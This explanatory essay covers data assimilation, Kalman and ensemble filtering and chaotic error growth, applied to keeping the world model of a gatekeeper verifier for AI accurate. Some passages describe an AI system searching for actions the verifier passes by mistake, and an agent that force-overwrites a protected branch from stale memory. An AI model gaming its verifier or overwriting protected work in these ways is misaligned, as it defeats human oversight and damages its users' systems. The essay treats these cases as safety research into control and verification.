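# Data assimilation and state estimation for keeping a verifier's world model accurate

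## What a verifier's world model must know, and the cycle that keeps it current

State estimation means working out the present condition of a system from imperfect measurements and a model of how the system changes. In very large models of the atmosphere or the ocean, the same task is called data assimilation, and it is done by repeatedly combining a model's forecast with new observations. Weather services and satellite operators depend on it every day.

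Some proposals for safe AI would place a verifier, or gatekeeper, between an AI system and the world. The verifier checks each proposed action against a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the world changes, including in response to the AI system's actions. It blocks any action it cannot show to be safe. This check has to start from an estimate of the world's current state. If that estimate is out of date, the verifier can let a harmful action through even when its proof is valid.

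### A check that went stale

Ordinary automation, with no AI agent involved, already fails in this way. On the night of 19 October 2025, a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the cause to a check that was correct when it ran. Customers' programs find DynamoDB, a database service, through DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

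That night one Enactor passed the check and then met unusually long delays. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The delayed Enactor then reached the service's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. At about the same time, the other Enactor finished and ran a routine clean-up of very old plans, which deleted the plan now in force. This removed every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers restored the DNS information themselves after about two and a half hours, but knock-on failures in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

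The fault was the gap between the check and the write. If the Enactor had compared the plans again in the same atomic step as the write, it would have rejected the old plan.

AI agents that write code or operate software have the same weakness. *StateWise*, a system for repairing agents' stored records, starts from a coding agent whose memory holds the entry that a branch of a code repository is unprotected. The branch has since become protected, and the agent overwrites it by force. *StateWise* (2026) makes the point that the same operation can be appropriate under a valid premise and risky under an outdated one. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test environment for tool-using agents, lists "stale-state execution" among its failure modes. In one case an agent assumed that an irrigation schedule existed and sent more than 20 queries with guessed identifiers, without once checking whether there was a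 schedule at all. (That is a looser use of "stale", since the assumption may never have been true.)

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on how agents can reuse earlier work, proposes that a result stays valid if no item in its read set, the data that the computation consulted, has changed since. The same condition can determine when a verifier's approval expires. A database can test it exactly, but in the physical world positions, temperatures and electrical loads change all the time, so the literal condition would void every approval immediately. A verifier there has to work with tolerances, which means knowing how far each quantity can move before the proof fails and how far it may have moved since the last observation.

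### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the family of proposals that includes the gatekeeper. The design has three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system can stay a black box because its output reaches the world only after passing verification.

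The formal version matters for what follows. Write S for the set of possible states of the world, where a state is the values of all the model's variables at one moment. Write A for the possible actions and O for the possible observations. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Given a state and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The set can contain more than one distribution because for some things, such as human behaviour, nobody can defend one particular distribution. A policy is a rule that chooses actions based on past observations and actions. The whole system consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. The model needs the state as an input, but none of the four parts supplies it, so somebody has to estimate the state, usually from instruments that measure only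 a fraction of it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but says that they "remain challenging to construct". A stronger objection is that the world may be too complex or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can account for the model's uncertainty, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world anyway, and that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The last reply is weaker than it seems, because an agent that succeeds at a long plan normally observes the world again as it goes. Its success would show that prediction works with frequent correction, but not that it works from a single starting estimate.

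### State, parameters and form

Three different things can be wrong with a model's prediction. In symbols, let the model be

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t); θ),

where x is the state, a the action, θ a list of fixed numbers called parameters, and f the form of the rules. The error can sit in x, in θ or in f.

Suppose a householder burns heating oil from a closed tank and models the tank as losing 10 litres a day to the boiler. The state is the number of litres in the tank, the parameter is the rate of 10 litres a day, and the form is the assumption that oil leaves at a steady rate and only through the boiler. If the last delivery was 50 litres short, the state is wrong. If the boiler really burns 12 litres a day, the parameter is wrong. If the tank has a leak, the form is wrong, because the model has no term for leaks.

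A single dip of a measuring stick largely corrects the first error. The second takes at least two dips, with some time between them. The third is much harder to correct, because a steady leak of 2 litres a day produces exactly the same readings as a boiler that burns 12. The householder will probably raise the parameter to 12, find that the forecasts now come out right, and keep losing oil. The model predicts well as long as nobody does anything new, but it wrongly predicts that switching off the boiler will stop the loss. This should worry anyone designing a verifier, because a verifier's whole job is to answer questions about actions not yet taken.

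So observation corrects the state readily, the parameters slowly, and the form of the rules hardly at all. It can show that something is wrong with the rules, but somebody still has to find better ones. Even a correct repair to the rules may help only a little. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) studied learned models of physical systems that let a conserved quantity drift, and reset that quantity to its starting value as the models ran. Prediction error fell by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent across three models, so most of the error evidently came from somewhere else.

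### Forecast, observation, correction

Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres on Monday, and the householder predicts it will hold 930 litres the next Monday. This prediction of the state, made before any new observation, is the *forecast*. The stick measures depth, and each centimetre of depth in this tank is 10 litres, so the reading should be 93 cm. The *observation operator* is the rule that turns a state into an expected reading. The actual reading is 90 cm. The *innovation* is the observed reading minus the expected reading, here minus 3 cm.

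Neither figure is exact. The boiler may have run more than usual, and the stick may have gone in at an angle. The householder therefore picks a value between 930 and 900, closer to whichever figure has the smaller likely error, say 905. This corrected estimate is the *analysis*. Kalman filtering and related methods calculate how far to move the estimate between the two figures. The next forecast starts from 905 and gives 835 for the following Monday. The householder then takes another dip reading and repeats the cycle.

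The householder could also treat daily use as unknown and estimate it along with the level. The errors in the two estimates are related, because if the boiler has burned more than assumed, the level is lower than forecast. An *error covariance* is a matrix that records the estimated size of the error in each variable and how the errors are related. With it, the householder can use one low reading to lower the estimate of the level and raise the estimate of daily use, which no instrument in the house measures. Weather forecasters use the same method on a far larger scale.

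The *observation interval* is the time between two successive observations of the same part of the state, here a week. *Latency* is the delay between an event and when its observation reaches the estimator. If a neighbour reads the stick on Monday and mentions it on Wednesday, the latency is two days. *Coverage* means the parts of the state that the observations constrain, either directly or through the model. *Observability* is stricter: it requires that a sequence of observations determine the whole state uniquely, given the model. If use is steady, two accurate dips a week apart make both the level and the daily use observable. If the householder adds a steady leak to the model as a third unknown, no number of dips will separate it from the boiler's use, and a flow meter on the pipe is needed.

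*Filter divergence* is a failure in which the estimate drifts from the truth while the calculated error stays small. An example is a householder who trusts the forecast so much that he dismisses every low reading as a slip of the stick.

Software agents can run a version of the cycle. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a system that helps web agents deal with deceptive pages. Veer rereads the live page before each step, then compares the step's result with the effect it had planned for. If the two don't match, it drops the rest of the plan and builds a new one from the current page. Each new reading replaces the old picture instead of being weighed against a forecast. This is reasonable when readings are close to exact, but much less so when tracking a satellite or a storm.

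If nobody dips the tank, a model that assumes the boiler burns 10 litres a day when it burns 12 will be 360 litres out after a winter of 180 days. With weekly dips, the error never grows by more than 14 litres before the next correction. The tank's error grows steadily, but errors can compound when a learned model runs on its own output, because each flawed prediction becomes the input to the next. *Drift-Resistant Navigation World Model with Anchored Epipolar Guidance* (2026) describes this problem in models that predict what a moving robot will see. *World Models* (2026), a survey, counts compounding error among the most important problems in training AI systems inside such models, and gives short runs as one common remedy. The survey also warns of "model exploitation", in which a policy trained on imagined experience adapts to the model's flaws instead of to the real environment. A verifier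 may face a similar problem, because an AI system that searches hard for actions the world model will pass could end up favouring the ones it passes by mistake.

### What a small error per step does to a long guarantee

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues bound how much an imperfect world model weakens a safety proof. Suppose the safety specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the policy satisfies the specification relative to the model, the policy will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is because the proof holds in the real world as long as the model is right at every step, and each step multiplies the lower bound on that probability by 1 − ε.

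If ε = 0.001, the model is right 999 times in 1,000. The guarantee is then 99 per cent over 10 steps, about 90 per cent over 100 steps, and 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, over 1,000 steps. A 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

The 37 per cent is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The true probability may be much higher, because a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm. The multiplication also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε limits only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is zero for these numbers.

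More importantly, ε has to cover the worst of the n steps. When a model runs without new observations, the worst step is likely to be a late one, because the estimated state has had the most time to drift. An error rate measured just after an observation is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at step 1,000.

Checking frequently keeps n small, but that doesn't solve the problem by itself. If ε stays at 0.001, a hundred successive checks of 10 steps, each good for 99 per cent, multiply back to the same 37 per cent. Observing more often helps by making ε smaller, because each step starts from a more recently observed state. It also gives the system a chance to detect that the model has failed and hand over to a backup policy, a simple and separately verified controller that brings things to a safe condition. More frequent observation does little to reduce the part of ε that comes from rules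 of the wrong form.

### Where the gatekeeper idea stands

The largest public attempt to build a gatekeeper, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it, with Dalrymple as director, to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs. ARIA described the intended gatekeeper as an AI system "tasked with understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents", with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

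The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped a competition for teams to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the teams were meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that faster AI progress led the programme to move £18 million from machine learning to general tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She adds that the programme turned to strengthening society's resilience, with cybersecurity as the first application, because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

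ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. The agency dropped a planned second call for projects on cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. Existing projects in that area continue to their scheduled end.

The shift changes how much the programme needs to know about the present. A proof that a piece of software lacks a certain flaw can cover every state the software could be in, and it stays valid as long as the code and hardware remain as modelled. Such a proof could have caught the fault at AWS, which depended on an unlucky order of events, because it would have had to cover every possible order. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, the company now plans to use formal methods even for systems like DynamoDB's DNS services. For power grids and supply chains, the current state still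 matters, because an action that is safe at one level of load or stock may be unsafe at another. Ammann lists both as later applications and still includes run-time monitoring, which compares incoming observations with the mathematical model, among the tools to build.

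## How prediction errors grow without new observations

How long a verifier can rely on its estimate of the present depends on how the estimate's error changes after the last observation. Some errors shrink without new observations. Suppose someone misjudges the temperature inside an unheated house by 4 degrees. The real and predicted temperatures both drift towards the outdoor temperature, so the gap between them narrows. If it halves every ten hours, it will be down to 1 degree after twenty hours.

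Other errors grow as a power of time. The householder's error about the oil level grew in direct proportion to time. If the boiler's daily use had varied at random around the right average, the typical error would have grown with the square root of time, and a wait four times as long would only have doubled it. A small constant force that a model leaves out does more damage, because the error in position then grows with the square of time. (Some errors in satellite orbits behave like this.)

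Small errors in a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, grow exponentially. Each error grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time.

### The time it takes to reach a tolerance

Write e₀ for the error just after an observation. Exponential growth means that after a time t the error is

e(t) = e₀ exp(λt).

λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which two almost identical states of the system move apart. Formally, it is the limit of (1/t) ln(e(t)/e₀) for a vanishingly small e₀ and a very long t. A system with many variables has many exponents, but the largest soon dominates how the error changes. If the largest is negative, errors shrink, as in the unheated house. Setting exp(λt) equal to 2 gives the *doubling time*, ln 2/λ, about 0.69/λ.

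Now suppose a safety proof holds as long as the error stays below some tolerance Δ. The error reaches Δ when e₀ exp(λT) = Δ, which gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e₀).

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) defines the same quantity for AI models in general, under the name "maximum predictable lead time".

If the error doubles every 1.5 days and the tolerance is eight times the initial error, the error reaches the tolerance after three doublings, so T is 4.5 days. If better instruments halve the initial error, the same tolerance is sixteen times the initial error, or four doublings, and T is 6 days. Each further halving adds another 1.5 days, so instruments a thousand times better would add about 15 days.

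The λ in the formula is an average, and in some states of the system errors grow much faster than this average, so a verifier would need an upper bound on growth over the interval ahead. Growth also levels off eventually. Two forecasts for the same date cannot differ more than the weather on two randomly chosen days of that season, and once they differ that much the error is *saturated*.

### Lorenz's two results

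The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published two findings that people often conflate as "the butterfly effect". The first, from 1963, concerned a deterministic system of three equations in which two runs that start almost identically end up with nothing in common. They separate at a rate that does not depend on how small the initial difference was. The formula for T therefore applies however small e₀ becomes, and a better measurement always extends the horizon. In principle the horizon has no limit, though each extra day takes more effort to gain than the one before.

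The second finding, from 1969, is less reassuring. Lorenz studied a flow with many scales of motion, from continent-sized weather systems down to small eddies. Errors grow faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from the second-largest scale to the largest, 2.5 days for the step before that, 1.25 days for the one before that, and so on. Extending the observations to ever finer scales then lengthens the forecast by 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 days and so on, and the total never exceeds 10 days. In Lorenz's simplified turbulence model, the limit was about two weeks. Predictability researchers now tend to reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this second result, and the rest of this section does too.

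### How fast weather errors grow, and the limits this implies

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran ICON, a physics-based weather model, several times from slightly different starting states. They measured how far the winds in the runs drifted apart as difference kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the wind difference. When the starting differences were as large as today's real uncertainty about the starting state, this energy grew at a rate of about 1.7 per day. The wind error therefore grew at about half that rate and doubled roughly every 20 hours.

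Much smaller starting differences grow differently. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) describe three stages. Errors first grow rapidly in storm clouds, where rising air releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the predicted clouds are unrelated to the real ones. Gravity waves and outflow from the cloud tops then spread the errors over wider areas. Finally, the errors grow through the large weather systems until, after about two weeks, even planet-sized patterns are unpredictable. In the most detailed ICON run, which used a 2.5 km grid, the energy of differences a thousand times smaller than today's uncertainty grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. After about two days, growth had slowed to the familiar rate of doubling in about a day.

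Today's weather forecasts begin with errors large enough to be in the last stage of growth already. Selz and Craig estimate that the initial error would have to fall to roughly 10 per cent of its present size before forecasts started in an earlier stage. Until observations become that good, forecasters are mostly in the situation described in Lorenz's 1963 paper, where each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by a day.

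Estimates of the ultimate limit have risen. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled in five days in one of the first global models. They also report a criticism, which Lorenz later accepted, that his 1969 model can illustrate a limit but not measure one, because it left out friction-like losses and the process that feeds mid-latitude storms. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's initial error tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. In experiments that compare near-identical runs of one detailed model, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts removes some random error and extends skill to about 23 days. For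 Indian monsoon rainfall, an entry on Encyclopedia.pub cites a limit of 20 or 22 days, depending on whether the model includes the ocean.

These figures measure somewhat different things, but they all mark roughly the point at which a forecast stops being better than a guess based on the time of year. None of them is a safe period for a verifier. If errors double daily, a verifier whose proof tolerates only eight times the initial error would have to stop relying on a forecast after about three days.

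### When the model is wrong as well

So far the model has been perfect and only the starting state wrong. Suppose the model also adds a steady error of b per day. The error then obeys

de/dt = λe + b,

and the solution is

e(t) = e₀ exp(λt) + (b/λ)(exp(λt) − 1).

The second term grows at the same exponential rate as the first. Apart from a constant, a steady model error acts like an additional initial error of size b/λ, and no observation can reduce it. The time to tolerance becomes

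T = (1/λ) ln[(Δ + b/λ)/(e₀ + b/λ)].

Here are the numbers for the earlier example, with a doubling time of 1.5 days and a tolerance of 8 units. The last column assumes a model error with b/λ equal to 1 unit.

| Initial error | T with a perfect model | T with a steady model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.5 days | 3.3 days |
| 0.5 units | 6.0 days | 3.9 days |
| 0.1 units | 9.5 days | 4.5 days |
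| none | no limit | 4.8 days |

With this much model error, even flawless instruments give barely more time than ordinary instruments and a perfect model. Observing more often helps because it leaves the model less time to go wrong, but observations don't reduce b. The same is true where errors shrink. If the person guessing the temperature of the unheated house also has the outdoor temperature wrong by 1 degree, the error settles at 1 degree.

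Real model errors aren't always steady, and some stay hidden until conditions change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a machine-learned model, AIFS, in daily operation since February 2025. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) reports that the model performed very well at first. Then ECMWF updated the physics-based system that supplies AIFS's starting states, which shifted the soil moisture values, and the model began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. It had learned a false link between wet soil and rain during training. ECMWF corrected the starting states and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture. Correcting the starting states alone would probably have hidden the false link until the soil moisture values next shifted.

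### Do learned weather models reproduce this growth?

A verifier's world model may well be at least partly machine-learned, and the verifier would need to know how fast the model's errors grow. Weather forecasting is the best place to test this, because learned and physics-based models forecast the same atmosphere.

The first result came from a 2023 study in which Selz and Craig gave Huawei's learned model, Pangu-Weather, the same starting differences as ICON. When the differences were the size of today's uncertainty, they shrank on the first day and then grew at a realistic rate, so after three days their energy was about half of that in ICON. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, they grew at almost the same rate in Pangu. After three days their energy had roughly tripled, but it was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Anyone who relied on Pangu alone would wrongly conclude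 that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability.

Newer and larger models have not fixed this. In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora. Some showed no fast early error growth. Others did, but it came from numerical noise spread evenly over the map, whereas in ICON it occurred where rain was falling. In two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when they ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. From about the second day on, errors in all six grew at much the same rate as in ICON.

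*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, and the results were a little better. In all four, errors moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The test could check for fast growth at small scales in only one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, and that growth was still missing. The model started with far too little spread at a scale of about 400 km and never caught up. In the other three, errors at that scale were already saturated at the start, so they could not grow further. All of these comparisons, from 2023 to 2026, used forecasts started on a single date, 26 June 2021, which the researchers picked for its strong storms over North America.

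*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, which also accounts for why learned models forecast so well. The models' training data leave out small, fast motions. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of those motions on the large scales without carrying their fast-growing errors. To test this, the researchers trained twelve networks of identical design on data of varying completeness from Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. The network trained on the most complete data showed butterfly-like error growth, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on the coarsest data. The latter network's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow, was about eight times smaller than the true system's.

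Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, but the 1-hour network's error growth was much closer to ICON's. This comparison is less clean than the one in the toy system, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times for each day of forecast and can add a little error each time. It also produced small-scale motion that its training data barely contain, and the researchers do not claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect. The toy system supports their explanation better, because networks that never saw the fast variables mostly kept the slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

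A verifier's model can therefore forecast well but give a poor estimate of how long its forecasts will stay accurate. If the exponent is eight times too small, the formula for T gives a time eight times too long. At today's level of observation error, the learned weather models seem to get the growth rate about right. But if observations became a thousand times more accurate, Pangu would predict that forecasts stay accurate for about ten more doubling times, which would not happen in the real atmosphere. The verifier has to get the growth rate from a source other than the learned model, ideally a record of past forecasts compared with what happened.

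### Skill beyond thirty days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim reach a more hopeful conclusion about the atmosphere. They asked whether some starting state would let GraphCast forecast the real weather far beyond two weeks. To find one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and repeated this many times. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less squared error than the ordinary forecasts, and the smallest improvement was 77 per cent. In a smaller set of 61, which they optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33.

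The method requires data from the period being forecast, so nobody can use it to make a forecast. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from describing the atmosphere more accurately. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, squared error at day four fell by 21 per cent, against 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather takes in only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap. But part of the adjustment evidently cancels GraphCast's own errors, as Vonich and Hakim accept. These results, from a larger sample, don't support the suggestion from their earlier test on a single heatwave that model error hardly matters. In that test, both models had shown similar gains.

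They argue that such long forecast skill makes most sense if small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the missing butterfly effect would not be much of a defect. That is possible, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toy system suggests otherwise, because its fast variables did set the pace for the slow ones. A toy system can't establish whether the atmosphere behaves the same way, though.

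Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, a longer theoretical limit would not help a verifier much. In GraphCast, too, small differences double about once a day after the first few days. Thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion, so a skillful month-long forecast depends on extremely fine adjustments to the starting state. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to higher-precision arithmetic to extend skill beyond two weeks, and no observing system comes near that precision.

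### Does chaos rule out an adequate world model?

These results support the objection from the previous section that the world is too chaotic to model well enough for a safety proof. The three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues are not equally strong.

The first reply, that a proof can account for the model's uncertainty, is correct, but the guarantee becomes less useful as the uncertainty grows. In the worked example, the uncertainty reaches the full tolerance after 4.5 days and is eight times too wide after 9 days. From then on, the verifier can approve only actions that are safe in every state within that range. Some actions meet this standard. An engineer can certify a bridge for any wind the site is likely to produce without knowing next month's weather, because errors saturate and the range of possible weather is therefore limited. But many useful actions would fail. The reply also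 assumes that the stated uncertainty is right, and a learned model that understates error growth would lead the verifier to approve actions it should reject.

The existence of a dangerously capable AI system would not by itself show that a verifier's world model can be accurate enough. Such an agent keeps observing as it acts, and it can also choose a plan that hardly depends on the unpredictable variables, whereas the verifier has to predict every variable in the safety specification. The agent's success would therefore be evidence of good short-range models of the things it relied on. This evidence is still useful, because the verifier could in principle receive whatever observations the agent used.

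The third reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the objection applies to every approach to safety. If no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. Even a thermostat, which keeps a house within a degree or two without forecasting the weather, seems to fit this argument, because a proof that it works needs a world model of how fast the house can cool between two readings and how much heat the boiler can deliver. But that model only has to predict minutes ahead. Chaos limits how long a guarantee can last on one observation, but each new observation can renew the guarantee. This works for actions that the system can still correct at the next reading. For an action that nobody can undo, the verifier needs either a forecast that covers the whole period in which harm could follow, or a proof that holds in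 any weather.

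## How an observation corrects a forecast: Kalman, ensemble, variational and particle methods

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published the standard method for weighing a forecast against a new reading. His filter is exact for linear systems, and most later methods approximate the same calculation for systems too large or too nonlinear for it.

### The Kalman filter for one variable

The householder in the first section forecast 930 litres of oil, read 900 from the stick and settled on 905. Kalman's method derives an estimate like this from the likely size of each error. It measures that size by the *variance*, the average squared error. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in litres. The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances.

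In general, let the model and the reading be

x(t+1) = a x(t) + w,

y = x + v.

Here a is the factor by which the model multiplies x, and any error in x, at each step; it no longer denotes an action. The term w stands for whatever the model leaves out, and the filter treats it as random, with mean zero and variance Q. The reading y has an error v, with mean zero and variance R.

Start with the forecast. Write P⁺ for the variance of the last analysis. The forecast error is a times the old error, plus w. Multiplying an error by a multiplies its variance by a², so the forecast variance is

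P = a²P⁺ + Q.

Next comes the correction. The filter adds a fraction K of the innovation to the forecast, and K is called the *gain*. The error that remains is (1 − K) times the forecast error, minus K times the reading error. Its variance is

(1 − K)²P + K²R.

A small K leaves most of the forecast error in place, and a large K lets in more of the reading error. The best K lies where the derivative of this expression is zero, so −2(1 − K)P + 2KR = 0, which gives

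K = P/(P + R).

Substituting this K into the variance leaves

P⁺ = (1 − K)P.

Suppose the standard deviation was 10 litres for last Monday's oil level, 20 litres for the week's use and 10 litres for the stick reading. The forecast variance is then 100 + 400 = 500 and the reading variance is 100, so K is 500/600, or five sixths. The correction is five sixths of the 30-litre gap, or 25 litres, which makes the analysis 905 litres. Its standard deviation is about 9 litres, slightly less than that of the stick reading alone.

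The gain and P⁺ depend only on the variances, so an engineer can calculate the filter's stated uncertainty before taking any readings. That uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether a reading confirms or contradicts the forecast. Both the gain and the stated uncertainty depend on Q and R. Calibrating the instrument gives a fair idea of R. Q is harder to estimate because it describes what the model omits, and engineers often tune it until the innovations are about as large as P + R implies. If Q is far too small, the filter can diverge.

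### An error that doubles at every step

Let a = 2, so that every error doubles between readings, and let Q = R = 1. Without readings, the variance grows from zero to 1, 5, 21, 85 and 341 over five steps. With a reading at every step, it levels off. Here is the forecast variance before each reading, for two very different starting points.

| Reading | State known exactly at first | State almost unknown at first |
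|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Second | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Third | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Fourth | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Fifth | 4.23 | 4.24 |

In the steady state, each cycle must return the same P. That requires P = 4P/(P + 1) + 1, or P² − 4P − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is 2 + √5, about 4.24. The gain is then 4.24/5.24, about 0.81. The corrected variance is also about 0.81, because P⁺ always equals K times R and R is 1. So readings of ordinary quality can limit an error that would otherwise grow exponentially, as long as they keep arriving.

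The filter's estimate has the smallest error variance of any linear combination of forecast and readings if three conditions hold. The model and the observation operator must be linear and correct. The errors w and v must average zero and be independent of each other, of the initial error and of their own earlier values. Q and R must be the true variances of w and v. If all the errors are also Gaussian, no estimator of any kind has a smaller error variance, and the mean and variance fully describe the state's probability distribution given the readings.

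Real systems violate at least one of these conditions. For example, the steady model error b from the previous section doesn't average to zero. In the doubling system, a steady error of 1 unit per step would leave each analysis off by about 0.3 units on average, without changing the calculated variance.

### Many variables at once

With many variables, x and y become lists of numbers and the coefficients become matrices. M is the model, H is the observation operator, I is the identity matrix, and a raised T means that rows and columns change places. The forecast is

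x_f = M x_a and P = M P⁺ Mᵀ + Q.

The gain is

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹.

The analysis is

x_a = x_f + K(y − H x_f) and P⁺ = (I − K H) P.

H P Hᵀ is the forecast uncertainty expressed in terms of the readings. P Hᵀ contains the covariance between each state variable and each forecast reading, which lets a reading correct variables that no instrument measures.

If all 20 litres of uncertainty about the week's use in the tank example come from not knowing the boiler's daily rate, the rate accounts for 400 of the 500 units of forecast variance, and last Monday's level accounts for the other 100. The filter divides the missing 25 litres in the same proportion, attributing 20 to the boiler and 5 to the starting level. Twenty litres over seven days is 2.9 litres a day, so the estimated rate rises from 10 to 12.9. If the true rate is 12, that is a slight overshoot, which further readings should reduce.

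### What goes wrong in a large, nonlinear model

The first problem is size. *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* puts the number of values to estimate in a global weather model at around a billion. The matrix P would then have a billion billion entries and fill about 8 exabytes. Forecasting P would take roughly a billion model runs, one per column, at every cycle.

Second, a nonlinear model distorts the distribution of errors. Wind power is proportional to the cube of wind speed. If the speed is 10 units, the power is 1,000. But if the speed is uncertain, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the average power is 1,120, because speeds above the mean raise the power by more than equally likely speeds below it reduce it. The forecast from the average state therefore differs from the average of the possible forecasts, and a bell curve in speed becomes a lopsided curve in power.

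### The extended Kalman filter

The *extended Kalman filter* deals only with the second problem. It runs the full nonlinear model once to get the forecast. For the covariance, it replaces the model with its slope at the current estimate, so M becomes the matrix of derivatives of each forecast variable with respect to each starting variable. It replaces H with a matrix of derivatives in the same way. The remaining steps are the same as in the Kalman filter.

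In the wind example, the slope at a speed of 10 is 300, so a standard deviation of 2 in speed becomes one of 600 in power. The forecast is 1,000, which is 120 too low. If the standard deviation in speed were only 0.2, the forecast would be too low by 1.2, about a tenth of one per cent. The approximation is good as long as the model is nearly straight across the range of likely states. An extended filter therefore depends on frequent or accurate readings, and it tends to fail when readings are interrupted and the uncertainty grows.

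The matrix P is as large as before, so this filter suits problems that have few variables or that split into many small problems. ECMWF uses a simplified version to estimate soil moisture from satellite measurements and other sources.

### Estimating the covariance from a sample

In 1994 the oceanographer Geir Evensen proposed a way to avoid the giant matrix. His *ensemble Kalman filter* represents the uncertainty by a sample of perhaps 50 or 100 complete states, called members. Each member is a plausible version of the present. The computer runs every one through the full nonlinear model and works out what the instruments would read in each case. It then estimates the covariances it needs from the sample. For two quantities u and z and N members, the estimate is

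(1/(N − 1)) Σ (uᵢ − ū)(zᵢ − z̄),

where ū and z̄ are the averages over the members. These covariances go into Kalman's formula for the gain, and the computer corrects each member with it. The method needs no derivatives, and the members can run side by side on separate processors.

If all the members were corrected towards the same reading, their variance would shrink to (1 − K)²P, which is too small because it omits the term K²R for the reading's own error. In the doubling example, the variance would be 0.15 instead of 0.81. Some versions of the filter therefore add a different random error to the reading for each member. Others rescale the members' spread to the correct size.

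The small sample causes a more serious problem. Two unrelated variables will usually show some correlation in a sample of 100, typically about 0.1, positive or negative. Suppose the filter corrects a local temperature using 100 readings from the far side of the world that are unrelated to it, each with an error as large as the forecast's own. The calculated variance of the temperature falls by roughly 40 per cent, but its real variance rises by about a third because all the corrections are noise. The sample size also limits the possible corrections, because each one is a combination of the differences between members. With 100 members, at most 99 of these differences are independent, far too few to fit millions of observations.

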